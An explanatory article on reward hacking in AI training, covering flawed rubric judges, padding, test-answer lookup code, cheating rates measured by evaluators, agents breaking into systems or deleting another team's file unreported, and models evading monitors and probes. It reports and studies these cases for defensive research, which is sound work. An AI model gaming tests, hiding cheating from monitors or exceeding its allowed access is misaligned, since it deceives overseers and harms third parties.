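Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to describe and sort 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit but the whole panel refused it. The cases fell into three types of similar size. The examples here are invented.

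| Type of mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the dose for the baby's weight and the maximum number of doses per day | Gives only the dose |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that a fever at this age is an emergency | "Young babies can get ill quickly, so watch her closely" |
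| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | States that a rectal reading is the most accurate | Recommends a forehead thermometer |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions barely changed during training.

More capable judges still make such mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required code to merge similar tests. GPT-5.4 gave credit because some tests were merged, even though others still repeated each other. Another criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user's prompt was in English.

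Clearer wording prevents some of this. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) recommends that whoever writes a criterion edit a response so that the correct verdict changes, then check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. The editing test shows that the judge's verdicts match the writer's on a few responses before training, but it doesn't cover the responses the policy might produce later.

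#### A warning from the policy itself

The weak verifier's scores kept rising until the end of training, so they gave no hint of when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric and have it write an answer. Then they hide the rubric and measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answer without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

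The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. Zero is a demanding target because the panel gave even the untrained policy 0.75 when that policy was shown the medical rubrics, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without them.

Within each run, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores. It also peaked within 100 steps of when the scores did, so a developer could have used it to stop training at about the right time without a panel. But the gap measures progress towards answers that fit the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect a bad rubric.

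### Criteria that reward longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the original model on 500 questions. When the panel's three models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. Judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

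| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Verifier failure can't be the main explanation, because the panel still preferred the trained policy when it applied the rubric itself. The strong verifier did help, since the overall rating in medicine fell by more than twice as much with the weak one. But better judging can't fix a rubric that omits something important, just as a proof checker can't fix a weak formal specification.

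Mahmoud and colleagues think the likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including certain content. About 90 percent of the weight was on criteria for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms" or advice to consult a doctor. Less than 9 percent was on criteria for avoiding something, such as false statements. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be wrong, rambling or misleading. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

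This can lower accuracy. Suppose each extra claim in an answer has a 20 percent chance of earning a point and a 10 percent chance of being false, and no criterion penalises false claims. Twenty extra claims then add four points and two errors on average. The policy scores higher by including them even if the reader needs none of them.

The data fit this account. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the policy's answers to a question met more of these content criteria, they also tended to contain more claims and more false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with how many criteria the answers met, so the policy probably made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

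This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train another policy on a rubric with more penalties to see whether the problem went away. They also told the judges without a rubric to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it builds in some of the preference for the original model. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

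### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides experimental evidence for a related cause. When a program adds up separate points, a policy can make up for a missed decision with easy extras, as answer A did. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they calculated the reward. They grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer satisfied every criterion in it.

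In the example of the feverish baby, one group could contain urgent care and avoiding aspirin, worth 7 points together, and another could contain temperature and hydration, worth 5. Answer A fails the first group and passes the second, so it gets 5/12 = 0.42. Answer B does the opposite and gets 7/12 = 0.58, so the better answer now scores higher with the same criteria and weights.

The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter policies with several versions of the reward. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, and *appropriateness*, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer gets the key decision right.

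| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Separate criteria, added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with extra conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

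The grouped criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The data doesn't explain it either, because a model trained to imitate example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model.

The researchers detected the bad incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. With grouped criteria, naming an item no longer raised the reward. A developer can test any rubric this way with only some grading.

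No version came close to the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so adding material still raises the score. Even with the rewritten groups, answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. In science, where criteria more often require a real derivation, grouping without rewriting helped much less.

He and colleagues rewarded a policy only when its answer met every criterion. In their experiments on following instructions, this policy scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for one that earned a fraction of the reward for each criterion it met. Their benchmark also requires an answer to meet every criterion, so it favours the first policy. All-or-nothing rewards can make answers harder to tell apart. When the medical researchers put all of a question's criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers they compared received identical rewards,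 so training could learn nothing from those sets.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

#### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same targets at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria each time the policy trains on a question. They score all the answers in a comparison on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

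On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which answers training favours. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, and suppose an answer leads its group by u points, made up of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on from separate criteria. If the program drops each criterion independently, the lead after dropping has

average = (1 − f)u and variance = f(1 − f)(c₁² + c₂² + …).

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points and the program drops half the criteria at random. Both leads shrink to 2 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for an answer that gained all its points on one criterion and 1 for an answer that gained one point on each of four. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that relies on one trick than from an answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

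They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter policies on outside benchmarks.

| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
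| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points when all were kept. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better result than any of the late averages. The method is most useful when nobody knows where the peak is, and it requires no extra resources to run. Each version had only one training run, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

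Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If two criteria measure the same thing and the program drops each with a 50 percent chance, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to half, and it improved gold scores in both subjects at every model size. Another method put more weight on the criteria that best separated the current answers. It ended with a lower gold score in medicine (27.0) than ordinary training, possibly because the policy was learning to game those criteria.

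#### Adding criteria against known tricks

In He and colleagues' early experiments, the policy learned to add self-praise such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge accepted it. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, which required the response to be free of odd material such as long self-evaluations and not to be cut off at the end. They also trained the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 from 0.515 to 0.728.

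He and colleagues report that the two criteria solved the problem, and that the self-praise returned when they removed the criteria. They support this with examples but don't report how often self-praise occurred with and without the criteria. Like any list of known tricks, the criteria also can't cover a trick that nobody has foreseen, such as the invented-policy refusals.

#### Watching for exploitation during training

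Researchers can test methods for detecting reward hacking by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment built for this purpose. The reward is an ordinary judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a planted feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a rigid format or self-praise. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts to increase its bonus at the expense of the task.

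The researchers planted each of the four features in two training sets, one on following instructions and one on health. The 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It began exploiting features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early on, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it in both training sets. After it did, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the 42.8 it scored before training and the 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

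The researchers then gave an AI agent the training logs, without the separate scores or any mention of the planted feature. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the trick was, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it began. With the better of two underlying models, the agent detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimated starting points were off from the reference points by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

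This is a promising result for a developer who has no gold judge. But all six runs contained exploitation, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted trick. The agent only detects the problem, so someone still has to fix the reward and train again.

#### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before a policy exploits them. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and so gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. In the paper's system, one model writes bad answers that pass the rubric and another revises the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did better than those trained on rival methods' rubrics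 in 13 of 15 comparisons.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar attack to measure how weak model-written rubrics are. An attacker saw the rubric and wrote the most useless answer it could that would still score well. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The researchers called a rubric hackable unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher, and nearly 99 percent of rubrics were hackable. This margin is strict, since a rubric can fail even if the honest answer scores slightly higher. Of the 12,147 exploits they collected, about a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on loose wording.

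To repair a rubric, a model proposes new criteria, and the system keeps only those that score the honest answer above the exploit. Dai and colleagues tested policies trained on the repaired rubrics using physicians' rubrics from HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark. A 9-billion-parameter policy scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on unrepaired rubrics. Most of that gain came from other improvements to how the system wrote tasks and rubrics. A version with those improvements but no attacker scored within 2.7 points of the full system.

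HealthBench Professional also subtracts 0.0147 from the score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 10,900 characters loses about 0.26. A policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote an answer of that length to the message "My baby has a fever". The penalty discourages padding, but it applies equally to detail that a patient needs.

#### Checking some requirements with code

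Some criteria don't need a judge at all. A program can count words or look for a forbidden phrase, and no amount of persuasive writing will change the result. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three scores between 0 and 1: a rubric score r, the share of code checks passed c, and a judge's overall impression g. For requests with at least one code check,

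reward = (r + c + αg) / (2 + α),

where α sets the importance of the overall impression. With α = 1, an answer with r = 0.8 and g = 0.7 earns 0.83 if it respects the user's word limit and 0.50 if it doesn't.

They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different combinations of the rubric, the overall impression and the code checks. Its average score over three benchmarks was 40.3 before training, 47.2 with the rubric alone, 47.8 with the overall impression added, and 49.9 with all three. The code checks helped most on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where they raised the score from 65.7 to 69.2. They raised the score on a writing benchmark from 58.4 to 59.3.

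These are gains in benchmark scores, and Weng and colleagues' main experiments don't measure how often the policies exploited the judge. The checks cover only surface features such as length, format and required words. In the example of the feverish baby, code could confirm that an answer is under 200 words and contains the word "urgent", but not that it tells the parent to go to hospital, so the answer "This is not urgent" would pass.

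## Automatic tests in coding and agent tasks

A program can compare the solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run a new function on inputs with known outputs, or confirm that an agent moved a file to the right folder. A reward that comes from such a check is a *verifiable reward*. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) writes that preference training relies on a learned judge, while a verifiable reward relies on a program, such as a *unit test* that runs one piece of code and checks what it returns.

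Developers adopted these rewards partly to avoid reward hacking of learned reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this reason when it published its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It had trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, without a learned reward model because it found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. R1-Zero instead earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek still used learned reward models to train R1 on general requests, where no simple rule could score the answer.

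Programs can also give a steadier signal than AI judges. In *VibeWorlding*, Ning, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to build and edit 3D scenes. For precise requests, such as moving a rock seven metres forward, a program compared the result with a known answer, and the average reward rose smoothly from 0.14 to 0.64. For open-ended requests, an AI judge applied a rubric, and the reward rose less steadily, from 0.04 to 0.37. The judge may not be the only reason for the difference, because the agent could earn partial credit on precise requests but not on open-ended ones.

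Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that a verifiable reward is still a proxy, because passing tests stands in for working code. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. If a model hacks a combined reward, Verma advises developers to make the total depend on a correct answer.

### A function that stores its test answers

Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the number of days in a year and supplies four tests: 365 for 2023, 366 for 2024, 365 for 2025 and 366 for 2028. A model could submit this:

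```
def days_in_year(year):
    expected = {2023: 365, 2024: 366, 2025: 365, 2028: 366}
    return expected.get(year, 365)
```

The function looks up the four expected answers and returns 365 for any other year. It passes every test but contains no rule about leap years.

The usual remedy is to hide some of the tests or pick inputs at random. If a function is wrong for a share w of the possible inputs, its chance of passing n random tests is

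(1 − w)ⁿ.

The table applies this to random years between 2001 and 2400. The second function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. That is wrong for 2100, 2200 and 2300, because a century year is a leap year only if divisible by 400.

| Function | Wrong years out of 400 | Chance of passing 20 random tests | Chance of passing 500 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 95 | 0.4% | Practically zero |
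| Every fourth year | 3 | 86% | 2.3% |
| Correct rule | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Twenty random tests almost always expose the stored answers, but they usually miss the second function's mistake. A test for the year 2100 would catch it, if somebody thought to include one. Random tests also need a way to check the output for inputs that nobody chose in advance. Sometimes a program can check a general property, such as whether a sorting function returns the same items it received, in sorted order. Many tasks have no such property. The tests could instead compare outputs with those of a program that already gives the right answers, but a developer who has one may not need a new one.

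Hidden tests are also little help if an agent can read them, change them, or interfere with the program that counts the passes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily store expected answers or edit the test files. It tried to detect cheating with hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. A failed hidden test is ambiguous evidence of cheating, because programs with ordinary bugs fail too.

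Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, and the gold reward came from a complete one. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, roughly 65 percent of the model's programs passed the proxy tests but failed the complete suite.

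The model's written reasoning changed during training. Given a sorting problem at step 20, it wrote an honest solution. At step 40, it submitted a trick and described it as a valid way to match the expected output. At step 140, it submitted the same trick, but wrote in its reasoning that the trick didn't solve the problem and would pass the tests anyway.

### How often current agents cheat

Models trained on tasks with loopholes may learn to exploit them and continue to do so in later tests. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore advises evaluators to look for loopholes in their own tasks. Several groups have measured cheating in leading models, but each defines it differently.

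METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried out its software and research tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks clear and hard to cheat on. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the newest models still tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding an existing solution, and they often succeeded.

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer.

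METR did not publish a percentage, but it showed how much the cheating affected its main measure, a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
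| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Each task limits what the model may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if the model goes beyond those limits, or breaks an explicit rule, to take a shortcut. An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions from every run. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated at least some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked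 systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaks.

The monitor can miss cheating, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Asking the models was even less reliable. They didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

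In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports scores of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 8.0 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest scores.

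Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Testing only for attacks on the scoring code would have missed this deletion.

Combining these results does not give a valid ranking of models. AISI asks models to hack within limits, which creates unusual opportunities to exceed them. Its monitor, METR's reviewers and Gray Swan's scoring may each miss different things. METR also says that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can change how often a model cheats.

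It is also unclear how cheating changes as models become more capable. In an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Both findings could be true, since a more capable model could cheat equally often but more skilfully.

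### Rewarding results regardless of the means

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* mentions that reward hacking might explain the break-in, and describes the target as a benchmark's answer key. METR's investigation in August found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, not stealing answers. Some of their tasks were reportedly impossible because files were missing, so honest work could not have earned a passing score.

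Whatever the exact motive, a reward that depends only on the final answer is the same for a stolen answer as for one that the agent worked out. A simple definition of good behaviour is enough to establish that agents shouldn't break into another company's systems. An AI judge that read the logs could have recognised the problem, but its verdict makes no difference to training unless it affects the reward.

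AISI had a smaller incident, also involving an impossible task. After a configuration error, a model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI notes that the attempt could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

### Closing the loopholes

Making cheating harder can reduce it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from information stored near the task. Simple changes to the environment lowered the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Task success did not fall, which suggests that the agents rarely needed the shortcuts.

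A reward can also depend on how an agent changed its surroundings. In the 3D-editing experiment, the reward for a precise request is normally the share of requested edits made correctly, so an agent that gets three of four right would score 0.75. But partial credit could lead an agent to clear away nearby objects so that a new one fits without a collision. Ning and colleagues therefore set the whole reward to zero if the agent makes any change the request doesn't authorise.

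The check compares the scene before and after the agent's edits. A request to move a chair allows the agent to remove the chair from its old position and add it at the new one. A request to rotate the chair doesn't allow it to add or remove anything. If the program finds any change that the request doesn't allow, the agent earns no reward, however well it did the rest.

After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on precise edits rose from 17.9 to 59.3 percent, and a 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 40.4 to 64.5 percent. Ning and colleagues don't compare this with training under an ordinary partial-credit reward, so the effect of the zero rule is unknown. They inspected the mistakes of the larger model and of leading commercial models, and found that unrequested changes were still one of the two main kinds of failure. In one case, an agent correctly added a tree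 beside a chest and then deleted an existing tree.

The rule requires a complete list of the objects in the scene and a request that determines exactly which of them may change. An agent with access to a real computer can affect files, accounts and other people's servers, and nobody can list every change it might make. Honest work on many tasks also leaves temporary files behind, so a score of zero for any unlisted change would punish it.

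Even in the 3D scenes, too strict a collision check would have been harmful. Objects often touch or overlap slightly by design, as when a fence post is sunk into the ground. If the check failed any scene with contact, the safest strategy would be to place as few objects as possible. The check therefore ignores small overlaps.

### Penalising cheating during training

If nobody can list the permitted changes, a monitor can look for signs of cheating and reduce the reward when it finds them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that could pass coding tests by overwriting them. The researchers tried an AI judge that read the programs and a probe that read the model's internal activations. They ran each training setup ten times, and most runs with a simple penalty from either monitor still ended in reward hacking.

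The researchers calculate when cheating should stop paying. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3, so a successful cheat was worth 3.5. The penalty was 3. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts, and the model can solve 35 percent of the problems honestly. The expected rewards are then

- cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
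- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn more, but not by much. If the model could solve only 20 percent of the problems, as it could before training, both strategies would earn 0.8. If the monitor were right only 70 percent of the time, cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt, at a 35 percent success rate, would earn 0.65.

This explains why easier problems can reduce reward hacking. When the researchers changed the mix of problems so that the untrained model could solve 49 percent of them instead of 20 percent, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100 to 60 percent. When hacking did emerge, it began about 70 steps later on average. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited AI judges only on hard problems.

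The calculation assumes that the monitor's accuracy stays the same, but training lowers it. In the three runs the researchers examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same outputs, so switching to a new judge after training would not have solved the problem.

The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first cheated in ways the probe already failed to recognise. Later its activations also shifted, so the probe gave lower scores to text it would previously have flagged. Dropping flagged answers from training, without penalising them, prevented this shift but did not stop the model from cheating in ways the probe missed.

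Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop the cheating. Larger penalties suppressed it more, but they also trained the model more strongly to lower the monitor's suspicion score. When the penalty was proportional to that score and worth twice the reward for passing, 40 percent of runs degenerated until the model returned only incorrect answers.

The researchers then combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging, and easier problems. They tested the combination in two other settings, where the loopholes were agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis and inventing facts for a biography. In the biography task, a simple judge penalty had no effect, but the improved penalty cut the rate of reward hacking by 86.2 percentage points. An improved probe cut it by only 9 points. In the medical task, both kinds of monitor lowered the rate by more than 22 points. The researchers conclude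 that no method fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance, and they recommend fixing the environment as well.

### Whether the model's conduct has changed

A model may cheat less because it is less inclined to, or only because it has fewer chances. Beigi and colleagues tested which was true by changing the reward partway through training. Visible cheating fell when they switched from incomplete tests to complete ones. But the model could still identify the gaps in the incomplete tests when asked, and it quickly went back to cheating when the old reward returned. When the researchers blocked some loopholes, it moved to the ones that still earned reward.

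They also identified patterns in the model's activations associated with judging whether a program was correct, predicting what the tests would accept, and reasoning about exploits. Suppressing these patterns reduced cheating and largely preserved coding accuracy. This is early evidence that a model's ability to exploit tests can be targeted directly, though some of the patterns are associated with skills that honest programming also requires.

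OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that infers what its grader rewards and acts on that inference. The company compares this to an image classifier that appears to recognise a disease in X-rays but has learned which hospital took them. A reward-seeking model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. Stricter tests would improve such a model's behaviour wherever it expected to face them, so good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

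The low scores in Gray Swan's tests therefore have several possible explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models to follow users' intentions more closely. They may also have removed loopholes from training tasks, giving the models less opportunity to learn to cheat. Or the models may be better at recognising a test. Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that models aren't trained on them, but a model could still notice that an unfamiliar scenario looks artificial. The scores alone don't show which of these causes matters most. They also don't show how much cheating fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, because METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions.

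Before these results appeared, METR said it considered GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI could find and report it. It warned that a sharp fall in misbehaviour in a later model could mean the model had learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator can't rule this out by testing the finished model, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

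Some evidence indicates that training changes how models behave, within limits. AISI attributes the variation between models largely to how their developers trained them, since capability didn't explain it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It suggests that training suppresses cheating only when models can still find an honest solution.

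Results from one model may also not apply to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the instructions explicitly asked them to look for exploits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended cheating from some coding problems to others much more quickly. The monitor experiments used only a Qwen model, so penalties might work differently on a model that learns to cheat more easily.

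### Letting agents appeal

If a task is impossible and the only verdicts are pass and fail, an agent can earn reward only by cheating. One proposal is to let the agent stop at any point and appeal, claiming that the task is impossible, that the instructions are ambiguous, or that the verifier is wrong, for example because it requires a format that nobody mentioned.

The agent's appeal would have to include evidence that someone can check or a precise question whose answer would let the agent continue. If a file is missing, the agent would name the file and its expected location, and a program could confirm within seconds that it is missing. The agent would also state the probability that its appeal will succeed.

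A separate verifier would then rule on the appeal. It would settle obvious cases using little computing power and pass difficult ones to verifiers with more, and finally to a person. If the appeal succeeded, the task would start again or the system would correct the reward. The developer would also learn about a fault that might otherwise have kept encouraging agents to cheat.

The agent's reward for the appeal would depend on a *Brier score*, which measures the accuracy of a stated probability. If the agent states a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 for a successful appeal and 0 for a failed one, the score is

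(p − o)².

Lower scores are better, so training would treat the score as a penalty. Suppose an appeal really has a 70 percent chance of success. An agent that says 70 percent has a penalty of 0.09 if it wins and 0.49 if it loses, so its average penalty is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the appeal succeeds | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
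| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the agent states a probability p and the true chance is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p equals q. An honest estimate therefore has the lowest expected penalty, and claiming certainty for every appeal has a higher one.

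The Brier score rewards honest estimates, but it doesn't discourage pointless appeals. An agent could file a hopeless appeal, state a probability of zero, and receive no penalty when it failed. The system would need a separate penalty for wasted appeals. The argument for honesty also assumes that the stated probability doesn't influence the ruling. If verifiers scrutinized confident appeals less, an agent could gain by exaggerating.

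The proposal predicts many false appeals, both from agents that invent faults and from agents that mistake a hard task for an impossible one. Requiring checkable evidence should filter out many of these, but it works best for simple faults such as missing files. Judging whether an instruction is ambiguous may be as hard as judging the task itself.

The opposite problem is that agents may stay silent, since only an appeal risks a penalty. The system could interrupt agents at random and ask them to estimate the chance that an appeal would succeed. A high estimate would count against an agent that hadn't appealed. Developers could also plant impossible tasks and penalise agents that don't report them, but agents might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those.

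An appeal also gives the agent a new chance to persuade the verifier. As a safeguard, the verifier can assess the task before reading the agent's argument, and a second verifier can compare the first verifier's assessments from before and after reading it. But this arrangement still depends on the top-level verifiers, which can also make mistakes, and it doesn't protect against an agent tampering with the system that runs the appeals.

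The idea is speculative and has no experiments behind it. It would help most in cases like the impossible tasks at AISI and OpenAI. It would help less with the cheating that METR recorded in 2025, where people had already tried out the tasks and agents could have attempted them honestly.

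## Formal proofs and program specifications

Unlike a test suite, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Lean is a *proof assistant*, software in which people or AI models write proofs that a computer can check. Its core is a small program called the *kernel*, which checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step follows.

A number is even if it is twice some whole number. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2a and 2b, is even, the author has to supply a whole number whose double is their sum. If the author supplies a + b, the kernel confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) follows from laws of arithmetic it has already checked, but it rejects the proof if the author supplies ab. Persuasive comments in the file make no difference because the kernel doesn't process them.

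Authors rarely write out every step of a formal proof. They use *tactics*, programs that search for steps or fill in routine ones. Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but the kernel rechecks the full proof they produce. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

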